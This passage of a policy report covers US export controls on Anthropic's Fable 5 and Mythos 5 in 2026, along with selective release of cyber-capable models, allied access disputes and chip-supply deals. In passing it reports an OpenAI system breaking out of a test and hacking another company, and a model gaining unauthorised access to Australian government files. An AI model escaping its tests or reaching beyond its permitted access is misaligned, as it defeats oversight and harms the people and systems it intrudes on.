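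Even if using the model is an export, the letter went beyond Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in listed countries. The letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Japanese. The Mayer Brown analysis accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. The government could argue that a Chinese agent can easily open an account in Toronto, but the same is true of most things sold online, and this argument would turn a rule about particular end users into a rule about everyone.

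The ECRA ground has no such limit on countries, but the section requires public notice and consultation between agencies. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, led by Sam Liccardo, sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, on what authority it had skipped them. They also asked what evidence Commerce had and whether it had judged all models by the same standard.

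In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the simpler case a government lawyer would make: export law has always covered intangible technology, a frontier model is an obvious dual-use item, and if a bypass might give foreigners its abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. This is a good defence of acting fast, but it assumes that access is an export, and BIS's earlier statements suggest that it is not.

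Anthropic had a possible defence under the EAR's exclusion for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence "plausible", but it looks weak because the millions of people who could use Fable 5 had no way to obtain a copy.

Treasury's sanctions law would have avoided part of the problem because it covers services, and Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But the law exempts "informational materials," which might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the private letter that BIS can send overnight.

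Judging by the published material, the case for the order was strongest when it stopped foreign employees from handling weights and weakest when it stopped a foreign student in California from chatting with Fable 5, since nothing had left the country in her case.

### The easing of 26 June and the withdrawal

Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

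With this letter, Commerce began to restrict access by the user's employer instead of the user's nationality. An Indian engineer at an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5, while an American at a firm not on the list still could not. The change made the restriction workable, since Anthropic knows which organisations it supplies, but it also meant that Commerce chose which organisations could be customers.

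Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, which carries a Reuters report on the letter, he recorded that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them before others raised them;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
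- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Anthropic went further in its own list of commitments. It promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a share of its compute for government research, and early access to its threat reports. Nobody has said what happens if Anthropic breaks one of these promises. The government would have little need for a formal penalty, because it has already shown that it can shut down a product in an evening.

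| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | Open to the public |
| 12 June | Licence for all foreigners and all foreign destinations; Anthropic closes it to everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Open to listed US organisations and their foreign staff | Still closed |
| 30 June | No licence requirement | No licence requirement |
| 1 July | Access restored | Public access restored worldwide |

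Not everyone regained access to Mythos 5 as soon as the legal restriction ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored access only to a set of American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including foreign ones. By then, no licence rule required it to ask for permission.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. The only known legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that some of Legion's developers work in Canada and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

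Legion's Canadian developers made it a well-placed plaintiff. The order itself barred Legion's staff in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality. If the plaintiff had been a purely American customer, the government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut it off.

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, because using a model remotely is not a release of technology, and that the models and their answers were informational materials. Legion would have faced serious obstacles, including ECRA's limits on judicial review. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that a court would reject the government's case, because judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. The separate litigation over the Pentagon's supply-chain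 label supports that caution. In August a judge in California called the Pentagon's action illegal, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), but a divided appeals court in Washington later ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports.

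Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after access to the models was restored, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Whether access to a hosted model is an export therefore remains unsettled, and a company that received a similar letter would have to argue the question from the beginning.

### Speed, cost and precedent

The order took effect faster than any other restriction on chips or weights has. Anthropic closed the models within hours of receiving the letter, and every user lost access at once, including any the government had reason to fear. Restoring access took 14 days for the first American organisations and 19 days for the public.

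Nobody has published an estimate of the harm. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one, and Legion's description of the harm as existential looks exaggerated for an interruption of less than three weeks. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because organisations were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Axios reports that allies' cyber defences also suffered. The timing was bad for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier. The longer-term harm is to confidence in American suppliers, since any foreign customer now knows that a letter it will never see can end its service the same day.

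The order is a weak legal precedent because the government withdrew it before a judge could rule on it and never turned its legal theory into a published rule. BIS did not rely on the theory in November 2026 either, when it restricted rented compute by regulating the chips. That rule covered hardware, not models, so it doesn't show that BIS has abandoned the theory, but an agency confident in the theory would have had little reason to restrict compute indirectly through the chips.

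The order still changed behaviour. HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews could be when a company that had cooperated with one still received an export ban. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the order a mandatory system of advance approval with less process than the voluntary one it replaced. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release its GPT-5.6 model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it faced no export order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

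Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that officials should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Congress has not yet passed a law that does this. The Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill on cloud access, would not set a standard for deciding which models are too dangerous for foreigners. In July Ted Lieu, one of the four members who had questioned Lutnick, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. They were responding to an OpenAI system that had broken out of a test and hacked another company, a danger that does not depend on the users' nationality.

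## Approved users and allied governments' access to new models

The June order excluded people by nationality and lasted 18 days. A longer-lasting practice is selective release, in which a developer or a government decides which organisations may use a hosted model before the public can, or instead of the public. Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this before the order, with models that are good at finding software flaws. The US government has since taken a larger part in choosing the users, and allied governments have had to seek access without published rules for getting it.

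### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

A model that finds software flaws can help owners fix them or attackers exploit them, depending on who finds them first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched it. The company launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that other owners of important software could fix such flaws before similar models spread.

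Anthropic named 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, all with headquarters in the United States. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these were based in more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before they got access. Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A Norwegian hospital network would rank low by that measure, because Norway has fewer than six million people.

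OpenAI's Daybreak works more through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, mostly security companies and consultancies, which use the models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a partner can build approved abilities into a product with limited functions, or have its own trained staff operate the model and give the customer the result; either way, the customer never gets the model. OpenAI has also worked directly with open-source maintainers. IT Pro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that more than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, joined OpenAI's patching initiative.

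| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak partner programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Owners and maintainers of critical software | Firms that protect other organisations |
| Size | About 50 in April 2026, about 150 more in June | 16 partners named in August 2026 |
| Countries | More than 15 in the June expansion | Named partners include American, French and British firms |
| Price | Up to $100 million in shared credits, then $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output | Varies with the partner's service |
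| Main safeguard | Security requirements for each member | The model stays with the approved partner, with logging, monitoring or identity checks where the work calls for them |

Daybreak can reach more organisations through contractors, even though fewer of those organisations hold an account. A French hospital that Anthropic would not have picked for Glasswing can hire Capgemini, a French consultancy on OpenAI's list. But the hospital depends on a contractor to find its security weaknesses, and security firms outside the programme must compete without the best tools.

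OpenAI divided partners' access into two levels. Daybreak Blue covers general defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers red teaming and penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that in August some members also received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse risky tasks.

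Anthropic moved in the same direction. In August it began offering Mythos 5's security abilities through other companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it opened a three-level scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
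- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission. They must show evidence of their work and can have up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

All three levels include Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model in the June order. The published conditions cover the applicant's identity, work and security controls, but don't refer to nationality. However, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". A British team that tests the national grid would therefore have to satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic, and the scheme doesn't list the officials' criteria.

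### Exclusion by country and ownership

Both companies also refuse to offer their models in China, Russia or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are controlled from countries it doesn't serve, including any that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singapore firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Shanghai company can't be a customer, even if all its staff and users are Singaporean. A 40 per cent stake is below the threshold, but Anthropic can still refuse the firm if the shareholder controls it in some other way.

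BIS now applies a similar headquarters test to rented compute. Anthropic adopted its version more than a year earlier and enforces it through its terms of service. This is quicker than applying an export rule because the company can close an account on suspicion, without evidence that a court would accept as proof.

An ownership test misses other kinds of ties. SK Telecom, for example, would have passed despite American suspicions about its links to China. A stricter test that counted Chinese revenue or factories would catch such cases, but it would also exclude many of the large American and European companies that Glasswing was set up to protect.

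### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that gave selective release an official form. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three steps:

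1. A developer asks the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, on the basis of classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

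The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 September could release it to partners on 1 October and to the public at Christmas, and still comply with the framework. The order has no provisions on allied governments. An ally that counts as a trusted partner would get the model after the US government, and any other ally would have to wait for the public release.

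Federal officials were already testing unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May all five of the main American developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. The June order went further by giving the government a part in deciding who gets access next. It was aimed mainly at Americans, since the bodies it mentions as needing help with access are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

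None of this is formally compulsory. The order states that it does not authorise requiring developers to obtain a licence or advance clearance before releasing a model.

### Who chooses the partners

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in late June followed much the same steps before the framework was ready. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. That wording doesn't make clear whether officials could reject partners or only saw their names. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to widen it within weeks.

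In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to choose the recipients itself. A repost of its article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. One said that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which the government and companies find and fix software flaws together, and CNBC's source said that it would put the White House in charge of approving companies. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided on "timing and scope".

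The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. A government can leave the release to the company and still have a say over the list of partners, and the June order has the two choose partners together. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless presents the denial as a contradiction of CNBC's sources. The claim about Gold Eagle is harder to reconcile with the order, which has the clearinghouse coordinate work on flaws and gives it no power over access to models. CNBC's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a document showing that officials rejected a partner under the framework.

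Later evidence gives some support to each side. In September a senior official said it was policy for the United States to review every new frontier model before it is shared abroad, which goes beyond what was acknowledged in the July denial. But Anthropic's October scheme gives the government a stated role only at the top level, and a two-day target for Defense Access leaves officials little time to vet each applicant. The government probably has the most influence over the strongest and least restricted versions, and much less over who gets slightly weaker ones.

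Companies that wanted to join the list had little guidance. The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but showed it only to selected technology companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. By then more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for its release, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). They argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest laboratories, because most smaller and open-source developers had not seen the framework. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

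The hacking tests should stay secret because developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. If a company knew the requirements, such as background checks and monitored devices, it could meet them, which would make everyone safer. Anthropic publishes conditions of this kind for its own scheme.

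### The requests from allies

The June order against Anthropic showed allied governments how little their status protected them. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order, and several delegations raised the matter with Commerce Secretary Lutnick around the opening dinner. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, which carries a Reuters report, says the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. Admitting a country would let its government decide which hospitals and banks to protect, whereas admitting companies one by one would leave that choice to the US government.

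No government appears to have announced an agreement. Lutnick partially eased the order on 26 June but did not give any foreign organisations access. He withdrew it four days later, which removed the immediate reason for an agreement but did not settle what would happen if a similar order were issued.

OpenAI gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while the Commission was still asking for Anthropic's Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 2 June that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Reuters still described the EU as seeking Mythos to study its implications. Both reports can be true if ENISA received the model for defensive work and the Commission, which regulates AI, wanted to examine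 it for itself.

OpenAI had been talking with American and European regulators about the use of such models, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for Cybersecurity Research and Threat Detection*. Competition between the two developers gave the Commission an alternative supplier. This alternative is of limited use against the US government, though, which can make the same request of both developers because they are American.

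### The UK AI Security Institute

On 25 September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them (carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. Politico reported the request first, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

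Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said that the White House wanted to review each model and secure American systems before partners received it. So the administration had not ruled out access for Britain but was asking it to wait, and Washington would decide for how long.

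The press reports don't give the date of the office's request, and the institute kept some access throughout the period. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September letter that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began to release it on 3 September, but had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model on two occasions within a month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only one identified in these reports.

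On 28 September, three days after the news of the request, the institute published results from its tests of Astra. It had done at least part of that work before 3 September, so the results are weak evidence that it could still get new models at the end of the month. Astra may also have reached the institute after American officials had finished with it, which would be consistent with the official's description of the policy.

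The administration changed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed this in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

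When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation. Almost all the public evidence for the reversal comes from the British side, as neither the White House nor the two developers answered Reuters' questions about it. Because the original request was informal, the administration could make it again without changing any rule.

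### Patching, testing and commerce

Allies want early access for different reasons, and delay harms some of their purposes more than others.

The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Many were in software used worldwide, so a British ministry benefits from a repair to Windows or Linux whether or not anyone in Britain has the model. But the partners will not check code that runs only inside that ministry, so Britain needs its own access to do that. It has had some access. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, though he did not say which models they used.

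Anthropic reported in June that models were finding flaws faster than organisations could verify, disclose and repair them. A few weeks' delay in access therefore harms an ally with a backlog of known flaws less than the controversy over access suggests. It does more harm to an ally that has not yet found any, especially if attackers get a comparable model in the meantime. Anthropic expected other developers to have such a model within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need access. Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June, at most about 0.1 per cent of that number.

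Delay harms independent testing most. A tester who finds a dangerous fault before release can persuade the developer to fix it or hold the model back. If the fault is found after release, the public mainly learns what has already gone wrong. Mythos 5.1 reached American organisations without being tested by the British institute. This was also a loss for the United States, because the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in June and employs specialists whom American developers don't have to pay.

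The American official's reason for going first is fair for a model that can attack networks. Each additional tester is another place access could leak from, and a foreign government with the model could find flaws in American systems before Americans had repaired them. This supports a short head start, but it is a weaker reason to make a close ally wait indefinitely, because that ally runs much of the same software and faces the same attackers. Allied governments also have their own incidents to deal with. In the week of the British dispute, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

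Most foreign businesses have been less affected because they can use the public version of a model once it comes out, and a delay of a few weeks does them little harm unless a competitor had it earlier. Security companies are the exception, because early access is a selling point for them. Officials who help choose the approved partners therefore also influence which security companies succeed.

The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, argued in June for shared benchmarks and processes for access across the industry, based on an open discussion of who should have access, how and when. Its paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that developers set the terms case by case for different users while governments try to regain some control, and that the question of who gets a model has moved quietly out of open politics into national security.

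For defensive work, this could mean agreeing on a level of hacking ability above which a developer releases a model in stages, with the same conditions for access for a hospital in Lyon as for one in Ohio. For testing, it could mean starting allied review a fixed number of days after American review begins, so that the British institute could plan its work and the developer could set a release date. The United States could still go first in both cases.

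The classified threshold is an obstacle to a common standard because allies can't agree on a benchmark they aren't allowed to see. The United States is more likely to share it with Britain or Australia, with which it already exchanges intelligence, than with Brazil or India. A common standard would therefore probably start among a few close partners, and everyone else would keep waiting for the public release.

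## Supply-chain alliances and national computing deals

Allied governments that want American AI have things to offer in return. American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, and they want cheap energy and Gulf capital. Since December 2025, Washington has brought many supplier countries into an alliance called Pax Silica. It has also made computing deals with individual countries, and these deals, unlike the alliance's declarations, specify numbers of chips.

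### Pax Silica up to June 2026

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the Pax Silica alliance in Washington on 12 December 2025. The signatories were probably the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that both attended without signing. KBS World's account is more likely because the Emirates joined a month later. Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, attended only as a guest.

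The founders agreed to keep supplies to the AI industry stable, to respond together to practices such as dumping, and to cooperate on software platforms, data infrastructure, chips and mineral refining. They also wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on a supplier that could use its position to apply pressure. According to VOA, the State Department said the aim was not to isolate any one country. In November 2026, China's foreign ministry nonetheless objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

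Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026 (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026), and India signed in February. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. By then, the alliance had 20 member countries plus the EU, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In the same week, 35 countries signed a separate declaration that favours growth over strict regulation of AI (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026).

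The most concrete benefit announced for members was a shipping scheme called Pax Pass. Members that send valuable AI goods through Panama would get advance approval, faster processing and checks on their cargo. This would help a Japanese company move servers it had already bought, but it would not entitle the company to buy them.

Some Indian commentators expected more from the alliance, describing it as a club whose members could together control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026). So far the United States has not shared control of its own chokepoints. BIS still decides alone who may buy American chips, and it can apply its rules to members.

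### The text of the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text and the State Department's announcement.

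The declaration's signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies", defined as the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a serious advantage. They also agree to protect "critical infrastructure", which covers the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains rely. The definition of sensitive technologies is wide enough to include frontier model weights, although the text doesn't mention them.

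The declaration gives no signatory a right to buy chips, rent compute or use a model. The closest it comes is in the preamble, which recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". A government that BIS refused could cite this phrase, but the declaration provides no quota, deadline or appeal procedure.

The duties are almost as loose. The signatories affirm that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor" and repeat an earlier commitment to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", which lets each country keep its own rules. The Chinese report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled goods and no binding export regime.

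Working groups are supposed to turn the principles into practice. The State Department's announcement, though not the declaration, proposes five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- adoption of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

Access to frontier models or advanced chips isn't on the list, though members could raise it in the group on supply chains.

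Israel's government described what it expected in more detail than most. Erez Askal, head of the national AI directorate, said in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that Israel would contribute its experience in defence and cybersecurity. In return, he expected secure supply chains and a larger role in protecting them. Neither he nor the announcement mentioned American chips or models.

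Half of the 20 member countries did not sign in San Francisco. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate. A footnote in the final text defines "super intelligence" as artificial intelligence for some participants, which addresses the objection to the term but not the other two.

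Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards, according to A News, citing the Financial Times. None of them seems to have been announced as a signatory by early December. The Netherlands matters most of the four because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The Dutch government already controls exports of those machines under its own law, so the United States benefits from those controls whether or not the Netherlands signs.

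### Membership and chip licences

BIS announced its new chip rule on the day of the signing. The rule's licence requirement covers Singapore, a founder of the alliance, and the Emirates, but was new only for Singapore.

Qatar also needs licences. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored an older licence requirement for three groups of countries, and Qatar belongs to one of them. At least three of the nine foreign signatories therefore need American permission to buy advanced chips. Portugal and Poland, which were not on the June list of members, do not need it.

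Nvidia's partners Supermicro and Dell told buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that they could not ship their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tyagi's *Singapore Reportedly In Talks With US To Retain Advanced AI Chip Access*. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his government had not confirmed the halt. His ministries were already asking Washington how to arrange "trusted access for Singapore companies", The Business Times reports in *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Singapore, a founding member, had signed the alliance's newest declaration two days earlier.

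Washington has a reason to treat Singapore differently. In the week after issuing the rule, the Trump administration blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has said that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes companies that break its own laws. Signing the declaration didn't change this, because it lets each government set its own policies. BIS has therefore examined the sales itself.

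The alliance could still help Singapore indirectly, because a working group on security would let it demonstrate the cooperation on enforcement that BIS considers when reviewing licences. Whether that improves Singapore's chances will only become clear once BIS has decided a number of applications.

US chip export policy does not appear to reward membership of the alliance. The administration ended licence-free sales to Singapore, one of the alliance's founders, while approving large sales to China, its main rival. Congressional committee figures reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* show that it approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of those chips never reached the companies, however, and Singapore's companies can apply for newer chips.

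### The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

Computing deals with single countries have been more specific. During President Trump's visit to the Emirates in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, estimated that 5 gigawatts could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centres and offer cloud services across the region.

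Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. At that rate, filling the campus would take about five years.

The first part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the whole campus, in 2026. Most of the campus was therefore planned without a commitment to particular machines.

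Washington approved chips more slowly than the headline figures suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of what the preliminary agreement would have given it in a year. If each of these counts as one B300, then by the National Law Review's ratings the calculation is

35,000 × 54,100 TPP ≈ 1.9 billion TPP ≈ 120,000 H100s.

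This one approval was more than twice the ordinary three-year quota of 790 million TPP that the three-tier plan would have set for the entire country, so even a cautious version of the new policy allowed the Emirates much more computing power.

The clearest public figures on deliveries come from Microsoft. In November 2025 it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). Microsoft owns and runs these machines, which are separate from G42's allotment.

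In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory, and to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States. G42 had removed Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure Washington before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Commerce Department made its 2025 approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but published few details, so outsiders cannot judge how well those requirements would prevent diversion.

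Those conditions mainly address theft and misuse, and they don't protect the buildings from attack. The Macro Butler (2026) writes in *The Week That It Was…*, an opinion newsletter, that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and that Iran also threatened the Stargate site. An American operator can refuse a suspicious customer, but it depends on the host country's air defences to keep the machines running.

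### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns and launched in May 2025. That month, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips for Humain's first phase, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. In November, the Commerce Department gave Humain the same approval as G42, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips, on similar conditions.

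Humain, a Saudi state company, planned to own data centres and rent capacity to others. That month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with it. The arrangement gives Humain more control than the Emirates would have over the American share of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the American tenant left, Humain would keep the building and any chips it owned, but would depend on American suppliers to replace the chips.

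Saudi Arabia obtained its approval to buy chips before Pax Silica existed, and it was not a member of the alliance in June 2026. Its money, energy and direct talks with the White House were enough to get the approval. For a country seeking chips, a direct deal of this kind has so far been more useful than membership.

### The American programme for complete AI packages

Most countries cannot offer the United States a 5-gigawatt data center campus. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies would propose complete packages of AI technology to sell abroad. Each package was to include chips, servers, storage and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

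The companies had to name the countries or regions they wanted to serve and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department, together with other agencies, would choose among the proposals. Those chosen could then receive diplomatic help and be considered for federal loans, guarantees, equity investments and political-risk insurance.

If Kenya wanted an AI system to help farmers identify crop diseases, it might have to buy servers from one firm, rent a model from another and find its own financing. A package could supply the servers and model together, with an American loan to cover part of the cost. Kenya would save time and might pay less at first, but would later find it harder to replace an American component with a Chinese one. This was part of the purpose, since the order was meant to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from American adversaries.

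The order did not promise any country a particular model or number of chips. It also required the packages to comply with export controls, so federal backing doesn't remove the need for a licence. Under the November 2026 rule, a package for Malaysia would be simpler to deliver if the chips went to an American company rather than a Malaysian one.

### Hosted services, chips abroad and joint ownership

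These arrangements divide control between the supplier and its partner in different ways.

| Form of sharing | What the partner has | Who can end it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
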